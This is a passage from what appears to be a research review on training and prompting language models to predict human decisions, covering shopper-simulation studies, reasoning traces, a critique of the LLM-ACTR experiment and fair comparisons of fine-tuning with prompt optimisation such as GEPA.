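They also showed how a model without a theory might help researchers find one. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. From the data, DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that participants counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert only to break ties. Written as a program, this rule predicted the choices better than the rules in the original study but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all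 of them, the participant had picked a product that had fewer positive ratings but was approved by a more reliable expert. A new rule that weighs both considerations predicted the choices as well as Centaur did. The researchers used Centaur to learn that a better rule was possible and where the old one failed, but the explanation is the new rule, which people can read and test on new products.

### Shoppers who leave without buying

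A web page can offer thousands of options, compared with the few offered at a time in psychology experiments. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict what real Amazon customers did next. The data cover 31,865 sessions by 3,526 people who had agreed to the recording. Only 14 percent of the sessions ended in a purchase. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the customer's action exactly, including the button clicked or the search words entered.

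They distinguish accuracy from believability, which earlier work had measured by having people judge whether simulated behaviour seemed human. Prompted models turned out to be inaccurate. The best of them, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 11.9 percent of actions. Smaller models did better than that after fine-tuning on other customers' sessions, as these percentages show:

| Model | Prompt only | Trained on actions | Trained on actions and reasoning |
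|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9 | 9.3 | 15.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.3 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3 | 16.7 | 17.3 |

The prompted models bought too often, overused filters and kept to their first search. People searched 2.8 times per session on average, over seven times as often as they used a filter. Lu and colleagues suspect that tests such as WebShop encourage the models' behaviour by rewarding purchases. In one session, a customer searched for "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling. The fine-tuned Qwen model predicted the correction, while Claude clicked on a 30-pack in the results, as an agent with an order to fill might reasonably do.

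Training on reasoning greatly improved the smallest model but raised Qwen's score by only 0.6 points. However, the test prompts for the models trained on reasoning also included a stronger model's reasoning for every earlier action in the session. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from training on reasoning and how much came from reading it in the prompt.

### Rewards for matching a person

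In a smaller dataset called OPeRA, some shoppers gave their own reasons, and the researchers collected a description of each person from surveys and interviews. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on it in several ways. The reward was for predicting the shopper's next action, not for finding a good product. These are the percentages of exact matches on about 900 actions:

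| Training | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Reward only | 24.7 | 12.6 |
| Imitation | 35.1 | 32.0 |
| Imitation, then reward | 39.6 | 34.2 |

Lu and colleagues also report results on OPeRA, but their figures for Qwen with imitation are identical to these, so they are not independent confirmation. They also report that GPT-4.1 reached 21.3 percent with a prompt alone, so a prompted Qwen model is a weak baseline for measuring how much training helps.

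The model trained only by reward predicted a click in 831 of 902 cases and never predicted that a shopper would leave, although shoppers did so 40 times. Much of this is because Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 points for correctly predicting most kinds of click and 1 point for correctly predicting a departure. Starting from a model already trained to imitate shoppers restored the balance. To test whether the model had learned about individuals, they gave it another person's description. Accuracy fell from 39.6 to 28.9 percent, below the 37.8 percent it reached with no description.

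A model can also raise its exact-match score through the opposite shortcut, predicting that the shopper will leave. In *Shop-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a larger set of shopping sessions and raised its accuracy from 16.8 percent with imitation to 27.7 percent with an elaborate reward. A 0.5-billion-parameter model also reached 27.7 percent, mostly by predicting departures. The scores by action type imply that about 27 percent of the test actions were departures, so a program that always predicted one would do about as well. Even for the larger model, about four fifths of the improvement over imitation came from departures, and it predicted 7.4 percent of clicks and 7.5 percent of searches correctly. The overall score alone is therefore poor evidence that a model behaves like a shopper.

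### Reasons that another model wrote

Claude, rather than the shoppers, wrote most of the reasoning in these experiments. Lu and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet each page and what the customer did there, and had it write a reason. If a customer clicked the filter for four stars and up, the reason might be that the customer wanted comfortable clothing and was looking for high ratings. Wang and colleagues used the same method to fill gaps in their version of OPeRA, which had reasons from shoppers for only 207 of 5,856 actions. Claude wrote the reasons for the rest, more than 96 percent of the total.

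Lu and colleagues claim that this text improves predictions, but state that it is not meant to reproduce what customers thought. *Recon* (2026) explains that this difference matters because a reason written after an action can fit it without explaining why the person didn't do something else. Wanting comfortable clothing, for example, could also have led a customer to read reviews or search for a brand.

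More recent work tries to make the reasoning about the shopper more specific. *OmniSimulator* (2026) reports that a model's ordinary thinking mode barely improved user simulation and that training on answers alone helped only a little. Training on synthetic reasons worked better, and focusing the reasoning on the user's profile, recent history and way of deciding worked best. *ShopMind* (2026) has a model track the shopper's changing state of mind and predict the results of several actions before choosing one. Both approaches infer the state of mind from behaviour, so better predictions support the inferred state but do not confirm it.

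### Rewarding a model for predicting risky choices

Instead of having another model supply the reasons, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, let a model develop its own. The model sees two options, such as 27 dollars for certain or a 90 percent chance of 25 dollars and a 10 percent chance of 92. It reasons in words, then estimates the share of people who choose each option. If $p_B$ is the share of people who actually chose option B and $o_B$ is the model's estimate, the main part of the reward is

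$$R = 1 - |o_B - p_B|$$

If 71 percent of people chose B and the model estimated 60 percent, it would receive a reward of 0.89. It also gets a small reward for following the format, which includes putting the reasoning before the estimate, but the content of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward.

The researchers used rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B on 13,102 problems and tested it on 1,462 others. Its mean squared error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0148, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points. Two versions trained to imitate the human percentages directly, one of them using Centaur's training method, scored 0.0144 and 0.0155. The differences between the three are small enough to be due to chance. Reward training therefore produced written reasoning without reducing accuracy, but it took far more computation because the model wrote 12 responses to every problem.

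It also required a capable starting model. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had an error of 0.0526 after reward training and 0.0162 after imitation. In its reasoning, the small model rarely calculated the expected value (average payoff) of the options.

### Does a good prediction make the explanation true?

Thomas Griffiths and Robert Wilson co-wrote both the Centaur paper and this one, which describes models like Centaur as offering limited explanatory power. Zhu and colleagues propose reading the trained model's reasoning as an explanation of human choices. That requires accurate predictions, which the model makes, but three other conditions would also have to hold.

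The predictions have to depend on the reasoning text, and there is strong evidence that they do. The untrained model's error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212 when the researchers gave it the trained model's reasoning. When they gave the trained model the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose to 0.0695, which eliminated the benefit of training. Reasoning from the two imitating models did not help the untrained model.

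The reasoning must also be faithful, meaning that it must name the causes that determine the estimate. Swapping whole texts can't show this, but Zhu and colleagues have better evidence from experiments in which they replaced the human data with choices generated by a known rule. In one, the artificial choosers always took the option with the higher expected value. The model's reasoning soon concentrated on expected value, but it still sometimes mentioned risk aversion, which played no part in the data. In another, the choosers tended to prefer the option with fewer possible outcomes. The model predicted their choices almost perfectly, with a reward of about 0.97 out of 1, but this preference rose only from about sixteenth to about sixth among the causes its reasoning mentioned most often, behind several that had no effect on the choices. A reader who trusted the most frequent explanation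 would have been wrong about these choosers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have encouraged the irrelevant causes because it still described the task as predicting people.

Finally, the causes have to operate in people, and the experiment provides little evidence that they do. The prompt asks the model to act as a psychological theorist and estimate what others will do, and a theorist may need to calculate expected values to predict people who never calculate one. The data are also group percentages. If 71 percent of participants choose an option, all of them may be following one procedure with an uncertain outcome, or 71 percent may be following one rule and the rest another. The model would earn the same reward in either case. Its frequent mentions of expected value are evidence about what helps a forecaster, though Zhu and colleagues suggest they are a reason for theorists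 to pay more attention to rational accounts of choice.

People found the explanations somewhat more acceptable after training. Twenty volunteers, mostly from psychology and computer science, compared the trained and untrained models' reasoning on ten problems each and preferred the trained model's in 61.5 percent of cases. The researchers had removed the predictions, so the volunteers judged how reasonable the text was, not whether it was right.

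The model can supply hypotheses, which researchers can then test on problems where two explanations predict different choices. These hypotheses may not be new, though. Zhu and colleagues think reward training mostly brings out ideas the model already contains, so a model trained before psychologists developed prospect theory, a leading account of risky choice, would probably not have produced the theory.

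### Recording people as they think

The think-aloud method, in which people say what they are thinking while they do a task, gives more direct evidence about intermediate steps. Psychologists have used it for decades, but it became less popular because transcribing and labelling the recordings takes a lot of work. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated this work and recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine numbers to make 24.

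*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) compares decision-making models that a program found using only people's choices with models it found using both their choices and their spoken thoughts. The models found with spoken thoughts made better predictions and had a different structure. This is some evidence that choices alone are not enough to identify the steps in people's reasoning, and that speech contains information about those steps.

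Lu and colleagues recommend think-aloud records for anyone who wants a model to reproduce people's actual thinking, although they used theirs only as examples for Claude. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026) does train models on the reasons that OPeRA's shoppers gave as they shopped. The full dataset has only 604 reasons for 28,904 actions, about one for every 48.

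Without such training, models imitate people thinking aloud poorly. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model read what a student had just said while using tutoring software and wrote the student's next thought. The model's output was, in the words of the paper's subtitle, "overly coherent, verbose, and confident". Someone who judged reasoning by its clarity would prefer the model's to the students', even though the model's is less humanlike.

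Spoken reports also have limits. People can't report influences they are unaware of, a problem that Zhang and colleagues raise about the shoppers' reasons in OPeRA. Talking can also slow people down or change how they approach a task, and a rapid choice may be over before anyone can describe it. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) notes that good verbal reports are hard to obtain. A model trained on think-aloud records learns what people say as they decide, which is closer to their reasoning than Claude's guesses but still incomplete. A cognitive architecture such as ACT-R, which Wu and colleagues used to train LLM-ACTR, avoids these gaps because researchers can inspect every step, but it simulates human reasoning rather than recording a real person's.

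## An experiment with traces from a simulated human decision-maker

Records of real people's decisions are expensive to collect. Centaur's training data came from about 60,000 participants, and few companies could study nearly that many of their own managers. Wu and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University, Bosch and Carnegie Mellon used a simulation instead. In their method, LLM-ACTR, they programmed a simulated factory manager in ACT-R, recorded 2,012 of its decisions, and fine-tuned a language model to predict them.

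The abstracts of the 2024 preprint and the 2025 journal version both report that the method did better than a language model using chain-of-thought reasoning. Such a comparison would directly test prompting against training on a humanlike decision process, but neither version contains one.

### Which stage to speed up

The task concerns a production line with two stages where defects can arise, pre-assembly and assembly. In the standard example, pre-assembly takes 40 seconds and has an overall equipment effectiveness of 88 percent, while assembly takes 44 seconds and has an effectiveness of 80.1 percent. Overall equipment effectiveness is the share of time the equipment is available, multiplied by its speed relative to its target and by the share of its products that are good.

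The manager has to cut the total time by 4 seconds while adding as few defects as possible. Working faster also requires more staff, which raises costs. The only decision is which of the two stages to speed up.

### How the simulated manager learns

An ACT-R model stores facts and procedures separately. The facts are small records, such as a stage's cycle time. The procedures are production rules, each of which pairs conditions with actions. A rule can fire when its conditions match the current goal and the contents of working memory.

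The simulated manager has 18 such rules, which make up three strategies. The novice strategy follows a fixed intuition, worded in the published trace as "assembly is always a good place to reduce time!" The intermediate strategy considers cycle time and equipment effectiveness but doesn't work out how they interact. The expert strategy gives each stage a weight, calculates how much its defects would increase, and picks the stage with the smaller increase. Wu and colleagues based this design on how Bosch plant managers decide. An earlier paper on the simulated manager, *VSM-ACT-R* (2024), describes its procedures and knowledge as observed in human subjects.

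Each rule has a utility, a number that represents how well it has worked so far. When several rules could fire, the program chooses among them at random, favouring those with higher utilities. The probability of choosing rule $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{U_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{U_j/\tau}}$$

where $U_i$ is the rule's utility and $\tau$ increases with the amount of noise in the simulation. After each decision, the program calculates a reward and updates every rule that contributed:

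$$U_i^{\text{new}} = U_i^{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(R_i - U_i^{\text{old}})$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for the rule's latest use, and $\alpha = 0.2$ is the learning rate, so each update moves the utility a fifth of the way towards that reward.

In the published trace, the rule that selects the novice strategy starts with a utility of 3.0. The manager chooses assembly and receives a reward of -2. The program subtracts the 0.2 seconds that have passed since the rule fired, so the rule's own reward is -2.2. Its new utility is

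$$3.0 + 0.2\,(-2.2 - 3.0) = 1.96$$

which is the number in the trace. The preprint prints the formula with a plus sign before the last term. With that sign the result would be 3.16, and a penalty would make the novice strategy more attractive. Wu and colleagues corrected the sign in the journal version. The numbers in the trace were right all along, so the mistake was in the text and not in the simulation.

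The trace covers three decisions, each made with a different strategy:

| Strategy | Choice | Reward | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Assembly | -2 | 3.00 | 1.96 |
| Intermediate | Assembly | 0 | 0 | -0.09 |
| Expert | Pre-assembly | 6 | 0 | 0.94 |

The papers don't give the noise setting, $\tau$, but if it were 1, the manager would begin with a 91 percent chance of using the novice strategy. After the three decisions, the chances would be 67 percent for the novice strategy, 24 percent for the expert and 9 percent for the intermediate. One success is not enough to make the manager an expert. Wu and colleagues ran each simulated manager for 15 or 16 decisions, until its behaviour became more stable.

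Part of this progress is built into the reward. In the first two decisions, the manager made the same choice and got the same result from its check of staffing costs, yet the rewards were -2 and 0. They differed because the reward function takes the strategy as an input, so a novice can receive a penalty for a decision that brings an intermediate none. The program therefore pushes the manager towards expertise even when the better strategy leads to the same choice.

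Statistical tests confirmed that the simulated managers improved. With the strategies numbered 0, 1 and 2, the average rose by 0.086 per decision. The step from novice to intermediate was harder than the step from intermediate to expert. Wu and colleagues say this validates a humanlike learning progression. But the tests only compare the simulation's early decisions with its later ones, so they can't show that real managers learn at this pace or in this order.

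On problems where the novice and expert strategies led to similar costs, the simulation tended to stay with the novice strategy and learned more slowly. This resembles a known human tendency: people often choose the option that takes less effort when the results are about the same.

### What the language model was trained on

The trace of those three decisions is 116 lines long. It shows every rule that fired, when it fired, the intermediate calculations and the changes in utility. For the main experiment, the researchers kept only the decisions, coding pre-assembly as 0 and assembly as 1, so the three decisions in the trace become 1, 1, 0.

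The researchers used Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The prompt contains the cycle time and effectiveness of both stages, an explanation of the problem, and the question of which stage to optimise, and it ends with "Answer:". They added a classification layer that turns the model's last-layer representation of the prompt into a probability for each stage, instead of having the model continue the text. They trained this layer together with low-rank corrections to the model's weights, a method that takes little compute and that FireAct and Centaur also used. The training minimised the negative log-likelihood of the simulated manager's decisions over ten passes through the data, with a fifth held back for testing.

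AgentTuning's traces included thoughts, but in LLM-ACTR's main experiment the model never receives the steps behind a decision. In this experiment, ACT-R supplies only a 0 or a 1 for each prompt, although the preprint's abstract describes extracting knowledge of ACT-R's internal process and injecting it into the adapter layers.

The prompt also leaves out the manager's earlier decisions and rewards and the trial number. A simulated manager may choose assembly on its first attempt at a problem, as a novice, and pre-assembly on its fifteenth, as an expert. The language model would receive the same prompt both times and would have to give the same prediction. It can learn which answer is more common for a given set of figures, but not how the manager changes with practice.

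The data came from 32 problem sets. If each of these is a single set of figures, the 2,012 decisions involve only 32 different prompts, with an average of 63 decisions each. In that case, nearly every test prompt also appeared in training if the researchers split the data by decision, and the test used only six or seven problems if they split it by problem. The journal version refers to "unseen problems", which suggests a split by problem, but doesn't state how many there were.

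### How well it predicted the decisions

These are the results on the held-out data. For the negative log-likelihood, lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, fine-tuned (LLM-ACTR) | 0.658 | 0.653 |
| Random guessing | 0.483 | 0.693 |
| Llama 2, not fine-tuned | 0.356 | 1.133 |

The fine-tuned model was right about two-thirds of the time, much better than the untuned one, but its advantage over guessing is smaller than the accuracy suggests. Its negative log-likelihood of 0.653 means it typically gave the manager's actual decision a probability of 52 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

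Wu and colleagues also tested how much the original Llama 2 already represents about these decisions. Without changing its weights, they fitted a logistic regression to predict the decision from the model's last-layer activations. The regression reached an accuracy of 0.64 and a negative log-likelihood of 0.63 according to the results table, though the text gives the second figure as 0.65. For predicting both the decision and the strategy behind it, which makes six possible answers, accuracy fell to 0.42 and the negative log-likelihood rose to 1.18. Uniform guessing among six answers would give an accuracy of 0.17 and a negative log-likelihood of 1.79.

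The researchers conclude that the model's representations capture the overall structure of learning but capture the reasons for a decision poorly. The second claim is well supported. The prompt for this test describes all three strategies but doesn't identify the one the manager used, so the model had little information to work from.

The first part of the test also makes the main result less impressive, because a simple model fitted to an unchanged Llama 2 predicted the decisions about as well as the fine-tuned model. The two figures come from different splits of the data, so small differences between them mean little, but they provide no evidence that changing the language model's weights helped.

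### The baseline that did not reason

The untuned Llama 2 could not use chain-of-thought reasoning. According to the methods section, Wu and colleagues read its predictions from the pre-trained model's log-probabilities. The printed prompt ends with "Answer:" and doesn't ask for reasoning, so the score depends on which answer the model gives a higher probability as the next text. In the terms used for WebShop and ALFWorld, the prompt contains no thoughts or examples.

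Chain-of-thought reasoning appears only in the appendix, in two replies each from GPT-4 and Google's Gemini to the standard example. Both models contradicted themselves. Gemini first recommended speeding up pre-assembly, taking its higher effectiveness as a sign that it could go faster without many new defects. In its second reply, it took the same higher effectiveness as a sign that pre-assembly was already close to its limit, and recommended assembly instead. GPT-4 first chose assembly, after assuming without explanation that pre-assembly could be cut by only 2 seconds. The second time, it counted any shortfall from full effectiveness as defects, which gave defect rates of 12 and 19.9 percent, and chose pre-assembly.

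In these replies, the same fact supported opposite conclusions, and either explanation would probably have satisfied a reader who saw only one. A plant manager couldn't rely on such advice. But four replies to one problem are only anecdotal evidence, and the researchers didn't score them against the simulated manager's decisions. The replies also came from different models than the fine-tuned one.

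The simulated manager was also inconsistent, choosing assembly twice and then pre-assembly within about two seconds of simulated time, so inconsistency is not evidence that the language models' replies were unlike a person's. But the manager switched because of what it had learned from rewards, while GPT-4 and Gemini received no feedback between their replies. A fair test of humanlike inconsistency would have to give the language models the same feedback.

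The experiment compares a trained classifier with an untrained model that had to answer immediately, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning on ACT-R's decisions works better than chain-of-thought prompting.

### Could a constant guess do as well?

The untuned model's accuracy of 0.356 is strangely low, because random guessing on about 400 test decisions would almost never score that far below one half. Something made the model systematically wrong. A simple calculation from the published figures, which Wu and colleagues do not make, shows why this matters.

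Because the task has only two answers, reversing the untuned model's answers would give an accuracy of $1 - 0.356 = 0.644$. This is 1.4 percentage points below the fine-tuned model's accuracy, a difference that could easily be chance because the sampling error on 400 decisions is about 2.4 points. Teaching the model only to reverse its answers would therefore produce nearly all of the improvement from 0.356 to 0.658.

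One possible explanation is that the untuned model gave the same answer to every problem. Its accuracy would then equal the share of test decisions that had that answer, 35.6 percent, and the other answer would make up 64.4 percent. A program that ignored the figures and always gave the more common answer would be right 64.4 percent of the time. If it also assigned that answer a constant probability of 0.644, its negative log-likelihood would be

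$$-0.644 \log 0.644 - 0.356 \log 0.356 \approx 0.651$$

The fine-tuned model scored 0.653. If this explanation is right, LLM-ACTR learned how often each of the two answers occurs but nothing about cycle times or effectiveness.

The untuned model's other score is compatible with this. If it had given the rarer answer a probability of 81 percent on every problem, its accuracy would be 0.356 and its negative log-likelihood about 1.13, as published. The loss on the held-out data fits too, since it began at around 0.64 and stayed almost the same through all ten passes. Wu and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the model was learning effectively, but a model that learned the proportion of answers early on and nothing more after that would produce a similar curve.

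None of this proves that the model's answers didn't depend on the figures. The untuned model's answers may have varied with the figures, but in the opposite direction from ACT-R's, for instance if low effectiveness counted as room for improvement in the model's answers but as a risk in the simulated expert's. Fine-tuning would then have corrected a real misreading. The two answers may also be about equally common in the dataset. The researchers chose the dataset's size to aim for 1,000 examples of each class. If the simulation produced that balance, a constant guess would score only about 0.5, and the fine-tuned model would clearly have learned something.

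Knowing the class balance would settle most of this, but neither version of the paper reports how many decisions favoured each stage. Wu and colleagues have released code and data samples, and anyone with the complete test set could find the balance by counting the zeros and ones. It can't be inferred from the random-guess baseline, because random guesses between two answers are right about half the time whatever the balance.

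### Adding the full traces

The researchers tried to give the model more of ACT-R's reasoning. They used a second language model to turn each line of a trace into a list of numbers, compressed these lists while keeping at least 70 percent of their variation, and joined them end to end. The compressed numbers clearly separated the different parts of ACT-R's activity, such as goals, working memory and utility updates, so the compression preserved the kind of step in each line. However, lines of different kinds also look quite different as text.

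In the first test, Wu and colleagues joined each of 240 compressed traces to Llama 2's representation of the prompt and used the combination to predict both the decision and the strategy. Accuracy was 0.71 with or without the traces, and the negative log-likelihood was 0.9535 with them and 0.9553 without. The researchers report no significant improvement and suggest several reasons. The traces contributed only about a tenth as many numbers as the language model, 240 traces may be too few, and the traces differ in length, so the researchers had to fill the gaps in the shorter ones with estimated values.

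In a second test, described in the 2025 papers, Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (*LLM-ACTR*) averaged the 240 traces into a single list of numbers and added it to an early layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 during fine-tuning. The resulting model's average negative log-likelihood on held-out data was 0.65, compared with 0.904 for the untuned model. Most of that improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, and adding the traces lowered the average only slightly and made it vary less over the ten passes.

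Even this slight gain may have little to do with ACT-R's reasoning. The added numbers are the same for every problem, so they contain no information about how the manager reasoned about any particular one. Training could also change them. A useful control would be to add random numbers of the same size and train those as well. If they helped equally, the benefit would come from having more numbers to adjust. The researchers compared their method only with fine-tuning that added no numbers, and they describe the influence of the traces as limited.

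### Comparing the model with its teacher

An anonymous reviewer for the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence rated Wu and colleagues' paper weak and asked whether the fine-tuned model performed any better than the original ACT-R model. The reviewer also found the notation of the utility formula very confusing. Wu and colleagues replied that they used ACT-R as a "grounding tool" for the language model, not as a baseline. Because they aimed to make a language model decide more like ACT-R, they compared the fine-tuned model with the same kind of model before training. A second reviewer recommended acceptance, and the journal accepted the revised paper.

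The reply makes sense for the study's aim. The simulated manager's decisions are the correct answers in this test, so it would be odd to ask whether a model can outperform the manager. But a comparison with ACT-R could have shown how much room there was for improvement. The simulation chooses its strategies partly at random, so two runs on the same problem can disagree. If they often disagree, an accuracy of 0.658 may be close to the best any model could achieve. If they nearly always agree, the language model has missed most of what it could have learned.

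Wu and colleagues also argue for combining ACT-R with a language model because only the language model can hold a conversation. That advantage is hard to see in this task. The prompt has fixed wording and four numbers, which a short program could extract and pass to ACT-R. The fine-tuned model doesn't converse either, because its classification layer returns only a probability for each stage. Slides for a 2025 talk on *LLM-ACTR* by Wu and colleagues show a prototype that recommends a stage and begins to give an "expert rationale", but the reported experiments don't test such explanations.

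The preprint's abstract also claims improved task performance, which the accuracy figures don't measure. They count a prediction as correct if it matches the simulated manager's choice, even when the manager is still a novice following a hunch. The slides define the cost of a decision as a weighted sum of the increases in defects and in staffing costs. To measure performance, the researchers could in principle have calculated this cost for the tuned and untuned models' choices, but they report only how well the models matched ACT-R.

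The simulated manager follows general patterns of human learning, but Wu and colleagues say that it still needs more detailed human data. Until it has been compared with such data, a language model that predicts it perfectly could still be wrong about people. The slides also list generalisation and the trustworthiness of the simulated manager among the project's weaknesses. The method has been tried on one kind of problem, with two fixed options and the same four figures each time. A real production line has more stages that a manager could speed up, and the researchers expect that handling these will require transferring ACT-R's perception, memory and goal-setting to the language model, as well as its decisions.

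## What a fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning requires

A baseline should differ from the agent being tested only in the component under study, so that the difference between their scores measures that component's effect. Wu and colleagues' baseline didn't reason in words. A prompted agent that does can still be a poor baseline if it differs from the trained agent in other ways.

### What else could explain the gain

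Suppose a paper reports that a fine-tuned agent completes 60 percent of its tasks and a prompted agent completes 40 percent. A reader has to rule out several other explanations before attributing the 20-point difference to fine-tuning.

The agents may run on different base models, and one model may have been more capable from the start. The results for prompted commercial models in Du and colleagues' table therefore provide little evidence about what reward training adds.

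The trained agent may have learned from a thousand traces while the prompted agent saw one or two, so the 20 points include the value of the extra data. A prompted agent can use a large set of traces too. DICE, for example, picks a relevant one before each action. In *Success Leaves Detours* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a program works backwards through past episodes and keeps only the actions that made later progress possible. The agent receives the result as a procedure with conditions for starting and stopping, and its weights stay fixed. However, the agent attempts the same task repeatedly, so the gains don't show that such procedures help with new tasks.

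Unequal effort can bias a comparison towards either prompting or fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions in earlier studies. Some that favoured fine-tuning had used models of different sizes or unequal numbers of examples, while some that favoured examples in the prompt had fine-tuned for as little as one pass through the data. Running a prompt optimiser doesn't guarantee enough effort on the prompt. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), the optimiser GEPA averaged 59.9 across seven benchmarks on a tight budget, compared with 59.0 without optimisation. The paper's own method, designed for small budgets, scored 63.5.

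An agent that writes long reasoning or samples several answers also does more computation per task, which alone could produce the gain. A fair comparison therefore allows the other agent as much computation. In *MMDynOpt-Agent* (2026), a reward-trained model kept a clear lead over voting among samples when both used about the same number of tokens. The size of a lead can depend on whether time or tokens are equalised. *AgentGrad* (2026) reports a lead of 5.3 points over GEPA with equal optimisation time, but 3.3 points with equal tokens. Total computation is harder to equalise because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, fine-tuning needs a lot of computation during training, while examples in the prompt need a lot when the model is used.

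A program that always gives the most common answer may also score 60 percent. Any comparison on a task with a few fixed choices should report that program's score, which would have settled most of the doubt about LLM-ACTR.

Finally, the trained agent may have memorised solutions to one kind of task. Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, argue that new questions of the same kind can't show whether a model has learned to reason or is recalling the demonstrations. They make the same point about worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt. One alternative they suggest is to demonstrate how A affects B and how B affects C, then ask how A affects C.

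In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained one model to read another model's ALFWorld traces and write a better prompt for it. They used four of the six task types for training and the other two for testing. If they had held out only individual games, the prompt-writing model could have memorised a good prompt for each task type and repeated it without learning anything from the traces.

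### The same data in the prompt or in the weights

Two controlled studies gave models the same data through both prompting and fine-tuning, and came to different conclusions. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash and facts about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training text put each tested celebrity's name before the description. In the test, the model saw the description and had to choose among four names.

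With all the text in its prompt, the model was nearly always right. After ordinary fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, which is worse than guessing. It chose the names of other celebrities, which had come after descriptions in the training text. The researchers then had a model draw inferences from the text in its prompt, including reversed statements, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set worked about as well as putting the text in the prompt.

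To test whether models could learn a pattern, Ghosh and colleagues generated strings of symbols from an artificial grammar and gave the same strings to 18 models, either as training data or in the prompt. A model's probabilities can't be compared directly between the two conditions, because both the weights and the input differ. They instead measured how well each model's probabilities separated valid strings from strings with a single error.

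After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model separated them almost perfectly. With examples in the prompt instead, most models did worse, although three with about 7 billion parameters came close to their fine-tuned versions. When the researchers changed the grammar's rules for the test, the two methods did equally well, succeeding only on the grammar closest to the original.

Fine-tuning therefore seems better for learning a pattern that many examples share, and prompting seems better for using particular facts in new ways. Neither experiment involved an agent, which usually has to do both. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that if all the examples fit in the prompt and the model retains them, fine-tuning can add at most what the model fails to extract from its prompt. Under those conditions, a large lead for fine-tuning would show that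 the prompted model failed to use useful information in its prompt.

### Rewriting the prompt from feedback

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated the work of a careful prompt writer. GEPA runs an agent on a few training tasks and records the agent's actions, its scores, and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. A language model reads this record and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger validation set. GEPA draws the next prompt to revise from those that score highest on at least one task. Always revising the prompt with the best average score produced about half as much improvement.

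One of the prompts was for an agent that answers HotpotQA questions by searching more than once. The original prompt only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, so the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the agent should search for the region.

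The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, the reward-based method that scores attempts against each other, on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Among the tasks, HoVer tests whether a model can find evidence for claims, IFBench whether it follows precise instructions, and PUPA whether it can get outside help without revealing personal information. Two other tasks test mathematics.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
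|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA used about 3,900 attempts per task on average, and GRPO used 24,000. But GEPA received more information from each attempt. On HotpotQA, its feedback listed the documents that the agent still had to find, whereas GRPO learned only from a score. The experiment shows that this kind of feedback is valuable for improving prompts.

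GEPA is the stronger method when attempts are scarce, but reward training can overtake it when they are plentiful. GEPA's advantage therefore doesn't show that prompt optimisation can reach higher scores than reward training. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained the same size of Qwen3 model by reward for much longer in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, which shares two authors with *GEPA*. On CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output, the original model scored 22.8 percent. A GEPA prompt raised this to 30.2 percent, and about 280,000 attempts at reward training raised it to 41.4 percent. On a hard version of HoVer, the three scores were, in the same order, 2.6, 10.1 and 19.7 percent.

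### One set of traces, used in several ways

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, Mohsin and Aali, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison than most studies because it gave several methods the same traces. Claude 5 Opus wrote 553 practice tasks in three areas: retail customer service, telecom troubleshooting, and finding the right tool in a large collection. Kimi K3 attempted them, and the researchers kept its 539 successful traces. They tested three Nemotron models on 114 retail, 114 telecom and 95 tool-search tasks from existing benchmarks.

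The plain baseline was a chain-of-thought prompt. The researchers fine-tuned each model on two versions of the traces, one with the teacher's reasoning and one with only its final tool calls, using 24 runs per model to find good settings. GEPA rewrote each model's prompt using the same practice tasks.

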